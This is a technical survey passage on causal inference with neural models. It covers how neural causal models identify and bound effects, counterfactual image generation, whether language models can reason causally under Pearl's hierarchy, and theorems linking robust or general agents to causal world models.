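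In theory, this test finds an effect identifiable exactly when the do-calculus does, provided that every combination of values has a positive probability. If two SCMs with this graph fit the data but give different values for the effect, NCMs can match both, so the search can find the difference. With less expressive networks, the two answers might be the same only because the networks can't represent both SCMs.

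In practice, the maximizing network minimizes

−(average log-probability of the records) − λ · log P(y | do(x)),

and the minimizing network uses 1 − P(y | do(x)) in place of P(y | do(x)). The weight λ starts at 1 and falls to 0.001 over 3,000 passes through the data, so fitting the records matters more and more. The two answers never agree exactly, so the test compares their gap with a threshold of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05. Xia and colleagues repeat the training four times on each dataset and call an effect identifiable only if the average gap is below the threshold by a statistical margin.

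They tried this on eight graphs with two-valued variables, using 20 random SCMs for each graph and 10,000 records from each SCM. The effect was identifiable on four graphs, including the front-door graph and the graph of the clinic that bases its recommendation on a test. On these, the gap slowly shrank towards 0. On the other four, where the effect was not identifiable, the gap grew quickly and stayed large. The test made no mistakes on two of these four, one of which was X → Y with X ↔ Y. The experiment took about 150 hours on graphics processors, whereas Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm needs only the graph to answer the same question.

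But a neural model also provides an estimate. On the four identifiable graphs, Xia and colleagues varied the sample size from 1,000 to a million records, with 25 trials at each size. They compared the NCM with an ordinary generative network that treats P(y | x) as the effect of the intervention. Both fitted the records better as the sample grew, but the ordinary network converged on the wrong effect on every graph except the one where P(y | x) equals the effect. The NCM was about as accurate as a specialised statistical method. With a million records, and with every variable except treatment and outcome made 20-dimensional, it was as accurate or more so.

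### Counterfactuals from neural causal models

In *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022) extended the test to rung 3 and to any combination of records and experiments. They proved that an NCM with a built-in graph can match any SCM with that graph on rung 3 as well, and that it satisfies every equation the graph implies between counterfactual probabilities.

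Those equations can be wrong even when the graph is correct about all interventions. In their example, a casino has three slot machines. It predicts which one a customer will choose and gives that machine a 40% chance of winning. One of the others gets 60% and the remaining one 20%. Customers choose each machine equally often, so on any machine they win 40% of the time, whether they choose it or somebody assigns it to them. The records and all ordinary experiments are therefore consistent with the graph X → Y, without a hidden common cause.

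But a customer who chose machine 2 would have had a 60% chance on machine 0. An NCM with the graph X → Y can't represent this and gives 40%, because it generates the customer's choice and the outcome from separate random numbers. In Yang and Bareinboim's terms, the NCM uses the graph's rung 3 assumptions, which are its strongest. The average effect is still correct, and only the counterfactual is wrong. Researchers could detect the error by recording each customer's choice and then assigning a machine at random.

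To calculate a counterfactual from an NCM, we draw random numbers, discard every draw that doesn't reproduce the known facts, and run the altered model on the rest. Training is harder than for interventions because the networks must fit several datasets at once. Xia and colleagues use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a second network to distinguish generated data from real data and trains the NCM to generate data that the second network classifies as real.

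They tested 32 combinations of four graphs, four questions and two kinds of data (records alone, or records and a trial). The questions concerned the average effect, the effect among people who took the treatment, and two kinds of direct effect. The adversarial version was more accurate on average than one trained on log-probabilities. The log-probability version did slightly better when the answer was identifiable but much worse when it wasn't, apparently because it tended to classify everything as identifiable. When the answer was identifiable, the adversarial version's error was consistently below 0.05 with larger samples, even when one variable had 16 dimensions.

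Calling an unidentifiable answer identifiable is the more dangerous mistake, because the researcher gets a single number with no warning that other numbers fit equally well. This can happen when training fails to find an extreme model, or even with perfect training if the true range is narrow. In the treatment example, the graph and the records place the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) between 7.1% and 8.4%. The gap of about 0.013 is below a threshold of 0.03, so the test would call the PNS identifiable. The error would be tiny here, but agreement within a threshold doesn't prove that the data determine the answer.

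### Estimating the whole range

When the highest and lowest answers differ, they bound the range that the data allow, and a researcher may want to know this range. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) defines the best possible bounds on a counterfactual as the lowest and highest answers among all models that fit the data.

The training method above is weak at estimating a range because the two networks must fit the data exactly, yet the push towards higher or lower answers must not vanish before they reach the extremes. Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, found that training became unreliable when λ was very small. They therefore train separate networks at four moderate values of λ for each end of the range and extrapolate to λ = 0. They prove that, under smoothness conditions, the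 estimated effect changes in proportion to λ near 0, while the misfit grows only with λ². A straight line fitted to the four estimates should therefore give the end of the range at λ = 0.

In one of their examples, the average effect could be anything from −0.427 to 0.361. Extrapolation gave a range of −0.430 to 0.363, while the trained networks without it gave about −0.450 to 0.388.

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with two older neural methods, BCCE and NeuralPartialID, and with Autobounds, which uses exact optimization instead of neural networks. All the graphs contain an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment, such as a random prescription. The table gives the average error at the two ends of the range, over ten datasets for each task.

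| Task | Autobounds | BCCE | NeuralPartialID | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument, two values | 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Instrument, three values | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Instrument and proxy | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Instrument and mediator | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Larger networks made both older neural methods less accurate, so their errors came from unstable training rather than a lack of capacity. Autobounds was exact on the two simplest tasks but didn't converge on the others. Its errors there are safer, because an unfinished calculation gives a range that is too wide but still contains every possible answer. Neural estimates lack this guarantee and can be too narrow. The new method also works only for variables with finitely many values.

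### Counterfactual images

Other researchers use deep generative models to answer questions about individual images, such as what a patient's chest X-ray would have looked like had the patient been older. Early methods of this kind typically assumed a known graph and no hidden confounding. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* reviews several of them.

Many newer models use a flow, a network that gradually transforms random noise into an image and can run backwards. Given a real X-ray and the patient's attributes, the flow runs backwards to recover the noise. We then change the patient's age and run the flow forwards with the same noise. These are Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction, with the noise as the background setting.

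The rank problem from the previous section also arises here. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) notes the reason, which is that the data don't show which noise belongs to which image. A model may produce a perfectly realistic collection of X-rays for every age and still pair each young patient's X-ray with the wrong older one.

Because there is no real counterfactual image to compare against, researchers often use three checks named after the axioms of effectiveness, composition and reversibility. A classifier should detect the new attribute, changing nothing should return the original image, and changing an attribute and then changing it back should also return the original.

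A wrong model can pass all three checks. The previous section described two models with independent noise, one that preserves everyone's rank and one that reverses it. Both produce the right distribution for each value of X, and both return the original outcome if we change nothing, or if we change X and then change it back. We can use the checks to detect a badly trained network, but not to tell which of these two models is right.

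Recent papers acknowledge this. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds causal structure to a text-to-image model and alters attributes of faces, such as glasses and smiles. The method reverses its changes much better than an earlier one, but the paper notes that this doesn't formally guarantee identifiability. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* concludes that much of the earlier work on counterfactual images can't support causal claims, because it never showed that the data determine the counterfactual images.

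That paper's guarantee from the previous section assumes that there is no hidden confounding, the true mechanism is the optimal map, the distributions are smooth enough, and the noise is independent of the attributes. Training must preserve that independence. Standard methods pair noise with nearby images within a batch, which can make the noise depend on the attributes, so the paper's method pairs them only among images with identical attributes.

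Weaker conditions are enough in some cases with hidden confounding. If we measure a variable that blocks all the misleading paths and strongly affects the distribution of the noise, it is enough for the mechanism to be invertible. Intuitively, a wrong pairing of noise and images may fit the data for one value of the measured variable, but it will generally fail for others.

The paper tests the method on ellipses, where the true counterfactuals are known. The noise is the shape of an ellipse, the attribute is an angle, and the outcome is the point on the ellipse at that angle. Given one point, the model has to infer the rest of the ellipse. Without confounding, the average error was 0.76% for the new flow, 2.3% for a similar flow without the optimal pairing, and 607% for an earlier flow.

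For real X-rays, the true counterfactuals are unknown, so only the three checks are available. When race was changed in the images, a classifier's score for recognising race differed from its score on real images by 0.05 percentage points with the new method and 8.64 with an older one. The older method did better when age was changed. An age predictor's error then differed from its error on real images by 0.45 years with the older method and 0.84 with the new one. Finding the exact optimal map for images would take too much computation, so the X-ray model only approximates the one in the theorem.

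*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* warns that the phrase "counterfactual identifiability" can mislead. Data may identify a single model within a restricted class, but this doesn't mean the graph and the data alone determine that model's counterfactuals.

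## Language models, agents and counterfactual reasoning

The neural causal models in the previous section start from a causal graph that researchers build in. Language models and most AI agents have no such graph, yet people often ask them causal questions. Pearl has long argued that such systems can't answer these questions from data alone.

### Pearl's argument about machine learning

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) placed nearly all learning systems of the time on rung 1. They tuned their parameters to fit a stream of data, and he concluded that none could answer questions about interventions it hadn't encountered, such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" A shop that wants to predict the effect of doubling a price has the same problem. Its sales records may cover earlier price rises, but customers may react differently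 this time unless market conditions are exactly the same.

Some researchers objected that deep learning is more than curve-fitting, because its practitioners try to avoid fitting the data too closely. Pearl replied that the objective makes no difference as long as it concerns only the observed data. For example, any objective that depends only on the records gives the same score to all five models of diet and blood pressure from the previous section.

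The argument has three premises:

- The system learns only from observations of the variables in question.
- It brings no causal assumptions of its own.
- Such observations don't fix the answers to higher-rung questions.

The theorems about collapse prove only that observations don't determine the answers to causal questions, though they can still narrow down the answer to a particular question. Systems differ in what they learn from and what they assume, and both are empirical matters.

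It is hard to be sure that a system makes no causal assumptions, because every learning method prefers some functions to others, and such a preference can act as a causal assumption. For example, a learner that looks for additive equations with independent, non-Gaussian noise can often identify from records which of two variables is the cause. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that deep learning can exploit many preferences that no causal graph expresses. But a preference can be wrong. A learner that always prefers the model in which a treatment does nothing will be right about the two-coin model A and wrong about model B, which has the same records. So the argument shows that a system can fit its data well and still get interventions wrong, but it doesn't show that a system fitted to data must get them wrong.

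Pearl did see a role for deep learning, which was to estimate the probabilities in formulas that the do-calculus derives from researchers' assumptions.

### What text contains

The premise about observations is plausible for a network trained on hospital records, but not for a language model. Medical journals report the results of randomised trials, which belong to rung 2. Engineering manuals describe mechanisms, and judges write about what would have happened if someone had been more careful. A language model learns associations between words, but many of those words are about interventions and counterfactuals.

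Pearl has accepted this point. He told his co-author Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof because he hadn't considered that the training text might itself contain causal information. He compared training on such text to learning from teachers who have never done an experiment and who learned what they know from books.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig et al., 2023) describes the same "loop hole" formally. It calls one SCM "meta" with respect to another if observing the variables of the first answers interventional questions about the second. Its example starts from a real correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. Suppose that wealth explains the correlation and that half of all countries are rich. A rich country has high chocolate consumption with probability 1/2 and, independently,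 many laureates with probability 1/2, while a poor country has neither.

In this model, a quarter of all countries have many laureates, but half of the countries with high chocolate consumption do. The records don't show whether chocolate is responsible. Suppose we also have a textbook with a causal diagram, in which arrows lead from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates. There is no arrow from chocolate to laureates, so making every country eat more chocolate would leave the proportion of countries with many laureates at a quarter. The diagram is the only variable in the meta SCM, and we learned its value just by looking at it.

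This doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, which compares questions about the same set of variables. Observations of chocolate and laureates don't determine what effect chocolate has. The diagram determines this only if it is correct, and Zečević and colleagues make correctness part of the definition of a meta SCM. Real text has no such guarantee, and they note that a model trained on it will also learn false statements. If every writer in a corpus repeats the same causal mistake, the corpus may look just like a correct one. A system that learns about causes from text therefore depends on the assumption that the text is reliable on the point in question.

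The gap between rungs 2 and 3 also remains. Suppose everything ever written about the drug in the treatment example reports one of two trial results, 25% survival with the drug and 40% without it. Someone who read all of it would know the average effect, but the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) could still be anywhere from 0 to 25%. An article explaining that the drug helps only people with a natural resistance could narrow the range, but its authors would have needed more than trial results to find this out.

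Researchers still use Pearl's hierarchy to argue that language models are limited. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026), for instance, draws on Pearl to argue that language models can't learn causal relations. The theorems alone don't establish this, so such an argument also has to explain why models couldn't learn causal relations from the causal information in text.

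### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues think that language models answer causal questions by reciting causal knowledge that people have written down, without understanding any of it. They call such a model a "causal parrot". They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the answer was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error.

They acknowledge that they haven't proved this. A proof would have to identify the causal facts in the training data, show that reciting them is the best strategy for the training objective, and show that the models do recite them. They consider the first two steps nearly infeasible and test only whether models answer correctly.

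One test consists of questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten letters. Another replaces the letters with words. Some chains are realistic, such as rising temperatures, melting poles and rising sea levels, and others are about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without worked examples in the prompt.

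| Model | Letters | Letters, with examples | Words | Words, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 20 | 80 | 27 | 67 |
| Luminous | 50 | 75 | 47 | 60 |
| GPT-3 | 45 | 100 | 33 | 73 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | not reported | 87 | 100 |

Not all of these improvements are real. Answering "yes" to every question about letters scores 75%, and the examples pushed Luminous and OPT towards giving the same answer every time. GPT-4 may also have seen the letter questions in training, because an earlier version of the paper was already online.

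The invented words are a better test of the conjecture. Nobody has written down what Quab causes, so a model can't recite it. Without worked examples, GPT-3 answered none of the six questions about invented things correctly, and GPT-4 answered all six correctly. Applying a general pattern of argument to new content is more than reciting, even if one stretches the conjecture to say that GPT-4 learned the pattern from text.

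In an SCM, X can affect Y and Y can affect Z although X never affects Z, so the expected answer isn't strictly correct. For example, let U be a coin flip, Y := 1 if X and U are both 1, and Z := 1 if Y is 1 and U is 0. When U is 1, X affects Y but Z is always 0. When U is 0, changing Y would change Z, but X doesn't affect Y. The test therefore measures how well a model follows the ordinary use of "causes".

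Results on causal graphs support the conjecture better. Zečević and colleagues gave the models only the names of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked about every pair in five wordings. On a five-variable graph about cancer, with twenty possible arrows, GPT-3's graphs differed from the reference by 7.0 arrows on average and GPT-4's by 7.4. GPT-3's answers also changed considerably with the wording. These results look like patchy recall. The models had no measurements to work from, so even a perfect score would have shown only recall of what people believe about these variables.

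On another graph, GPT-4 gave no answer on whether two people called John and Mary would phone after an earthquake, because it had no information about them. The reference graph has arrows there, but the lack of an answer is reasonable, since general knowledge doesn't determine what two unknown people would do.

### Deriving an answer from stated premises

A model that answers a causal question correctly may have recalled the answer, derived it from premises in the question, or learned the mechanism from data. Pearl's argument is about learning from data, but most tests of language models measure recall or derivation.

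Pearl's test of ChatGPT is a case of derivation. He asked it whether the prisoner in the firing squad example from the first section would have lived if one of the two soldiers had held his fire. Pearl told Mackenzie that the program first made irrelevant remarks about the dangers of shooting people. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead, and explained that either shot was sufficient. By then, the premises included that each soldier always fires on the signal and that one shot is enough to kill. Together with the fact that the signal was given, these premises entail the answer in L3, so ChatGPT needed no data about executions to give it.

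Pearl gave this answer an A+ but still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said that if you asked it about inoculations in a problem with the same causal structure, you would have to prompt it again from scratch. A test could refute this claim about how one program generalises. The results with invented words are some evidence against it for GPT-4, though only for very simple structures. Pearl remains sceptical of language models, and in January 2026 he and Harris discussed why they won't lead to artificial general intelligence in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026).

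CLadder and Corr2Cause, two benchmarks that Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, test derivation more thoroughly. A CLadder question describes a causal graph and some probabilities in words, then asks a yes-or-no question from one of the three rungs. A causal inference program computes the correct answer. GPT-4 got about 70% right with a prompt that led it through the steps of the calculation. Corr2Cause states which variables are correlated and which are independent, and asks whether a causal claim follows. Existing models did little better than chance. Models fine-tuned on the task did well until the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. These scores are too old to be good evidence about the models of 2026.

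A perfect score on either benchmark would show that a model can reason from causal premises. The question's author supplies those premises, so the score wouldn't show whether the model can find correct premises about the world. Conversely, a system that has learned how a machine works by operating it may still fail at word problems about causal graphs.

### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

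Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply to both Pearl and the parrot account in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They distinguish passive data from observational data. A learner is passive if it doesn't choose what happens, but the data it receives may still describe somebody else's interventions. For example, someone who reads a scientific paper about an experiment learns passively from interventional data.

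A passive learner can also learn a method of experimenting. Suppose it studies transcripts in which an expert meets a new system each time, intervenes on every variable in turn, and uses the results to reach a goal. The interventions follow a fixed routine that is easy to copy. Once the learner has carried out this routine on a new system, it has all the information it needs to reach the goal. Theorems about the limits of observational data don't rule this out, because the learner now has experimental results.

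Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a neural network that learned only to imitate an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with new random causal links. The network had five steps to experiment and then had to make a given variable as large as possible. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the test D was the strongest influence on E. The network still achieved close to the best possible score, so it must have discovered the link from its own experiments. Its choices were much closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. Further tests confirmed that the network needed to intervene rather than just observe.

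In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which ones. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a word game, one of three features (colour, shape or texture) secretly determined which object was the correct choice. The model could change an object's features to find out which mattered. The prompt contained four example games, which used only two of the three features as the secret one. Chinchilla could then play correctly when the third feature was the secret one, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

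Explanations can even make up for data that don't distinguish between hypotheses. In another experiment, the right object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the networks couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape went on to choose by shape, and those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. This is the same loophole in the hierarchy theorem, since the explanations contain causal information that the rewards don't.

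These results don't contradict the theorems, because the training data contain interventions and the learner also intervenes at test time. They do show that a model trained only to predict data isn't necessarily confined to rung 1. The experiments used small systems without feedback loops, and Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning.

Imitation can also go wrong when the expert knows something that the transcript leaves out. In the treatment example, if the transcript left out the blood pressure on which doctors base their prescriptions, the drug would look helpful. The expert in the experiments had no such hidden information, but many people who write on the internet do.

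All these tasks are on rung 2. They require the network to identify which action works best, but never to infer what would have happened in an earlier episode if it had acted differently.

### Agents that cope with change

An agent that acts on its environment collects rung 2 data, as long as no hidden factor influences both its choices and their results. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, is at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn that one move wins more often than another. Without a causal model, it can't draw conclusions about a move it has never tried, or about the combined effect of two actions it has only tried separately.

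Pearl had also claimed in 2018 that a system needs a causal model to remain reliable when its environment changes. Richens and Everitt proved a version of this claim. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision, perhaps after seeing some of the variables in its environment, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. It rests on these assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the environment, as in diagnosis or forecasting.
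- The variables include all common causes, though the agent needn't observe them all.
- Some change in the environment would change the best decision.
- The agent still decides well after any local intervention on any variable, and after any random mixture of such interventions, when we tell it what has changed.

A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on other variables, such as "set X to 1" or "swap 0 and 1". An agent "decides well" if its average score is within δ of the best possible score.

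If δ is 0, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the score. This holds for all decision tasks except a set of measure zero. The exceptions include environments where a variable affects how much the score varies but not its average, so it never matters to the decision.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has to predict whether patients in the treatment example will survive, without any other information about them, and gets one point for each correct prediction. We tell it that a random fraction q of patients will survive by some other means and that everybody else will get the drug. As q increases, the best prediction changes from death to survival when the overall survival rate passes 1/2. If the agent switches at q = 1/3, the survival rate p with the drug must satisfy

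1/3 + 2/3 · p = 1/2,

so p = 0.25. If we withhold the drug instead, the agent switches at q = 1/6, which gives 0.4. These are the rates we calculated from the equations in the first section. The agent never told us a probability, but its decisions reveal that the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points.

If δ is 0.05, the agent may switch a little too early or too late, so our estimate of the 0.25 could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.29. Richens and Everitt prove that for small δ such errors grow in proportion to δ, and that the reconstructed graph may lack some weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find good decisions after any such change.

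The reconstruction yields a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a graph and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The network answers every L2 question about the variables that influence the score, but it can't answer L3 questions, and Richens and Everitt don't claim that it can. For example, the two-coin models A and C agree under every intervention, so the same decisions are best in both, and we can't tell from an agent's decisions which model describes its environment.

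The theorem doesn't explain how an agent could acquire this knowledge. It assumes that the agent already copes with interventions, which Pearl thought a system fitted to observations couldn't do. The two results are consistent, because an agent can't be reliably robust if its training data and built-in preferences don't determine the causal structure. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that learns from labelled cases. The cases alone don't show whether the label causes the features or the other way round, but the classifier would need this information to adapt to every change.

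Real agents may not be as robust as the theorem assumes. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports tests of agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. For most of the models tested, success rates fell sharply after even mild visual changes. The theorem therefore doesn't show that these agents have an accurate causal model.

Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to agents whose decisions affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up on that case.

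### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that has to reach many different goals in a fixed environment. The term "world model" is ambiguous and has been applied to video generators, learned simulators and much else (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

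They assume finitely many states, all reachable from one another, which the agent can observe fully. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the workshop, then press the button, then see the light go on", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

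The agent's choices then determine every transition probability P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

We extract a probability by offering the agent a bet. Suppose a button works with an unknown probability each time it is pressed. The agent must press it 100 times and chooses between two goals, "it works at most k times" and "it works more than k times". Its first action shows which goal it chose. If the true probability is 0.3, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards, so we estimate the probability as 30/100. These goals have a depth of 201, because each press involves two subgoals and the first action adds one. For an imperfect agent with δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.05.

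Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent optimizes only the immediate result of its next action, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error, although the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising its choices. The paper also shows that goals with a simpler structure are enough.

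These theorems show that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Transition probabilities belong to rung 2 because they give the effects of actions, but they cover only the agent's own actions. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp and a buzzer in the same time step. The transition probabilities are the same whether the lamp's circuit powers the buzzer or the buzzer's circuit powers the lamp. An agent that can only press the button can reach all its goals without knowing which is true, but if somebody removed the lamp, the agent would need to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, and suggest that agents' abilities may form a hierarchy like Pearl's.

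According to Richens and colleagues, a world model supports counterfactuals only "with additional structural assumptions". Suppose a robot can try to open a door by pushing or pulling, and each works half the time. It pushes, and the door stays shut. If pulling works exactly when pushing doesn't, pulling would have opened the door. If both fail exactly when the door is locked, pulling would have failed too. When the robot gets only one attempt at each door, the transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether pulling would have worked. They would determine this if pulling always worked, as in the collapse with the copied coin.
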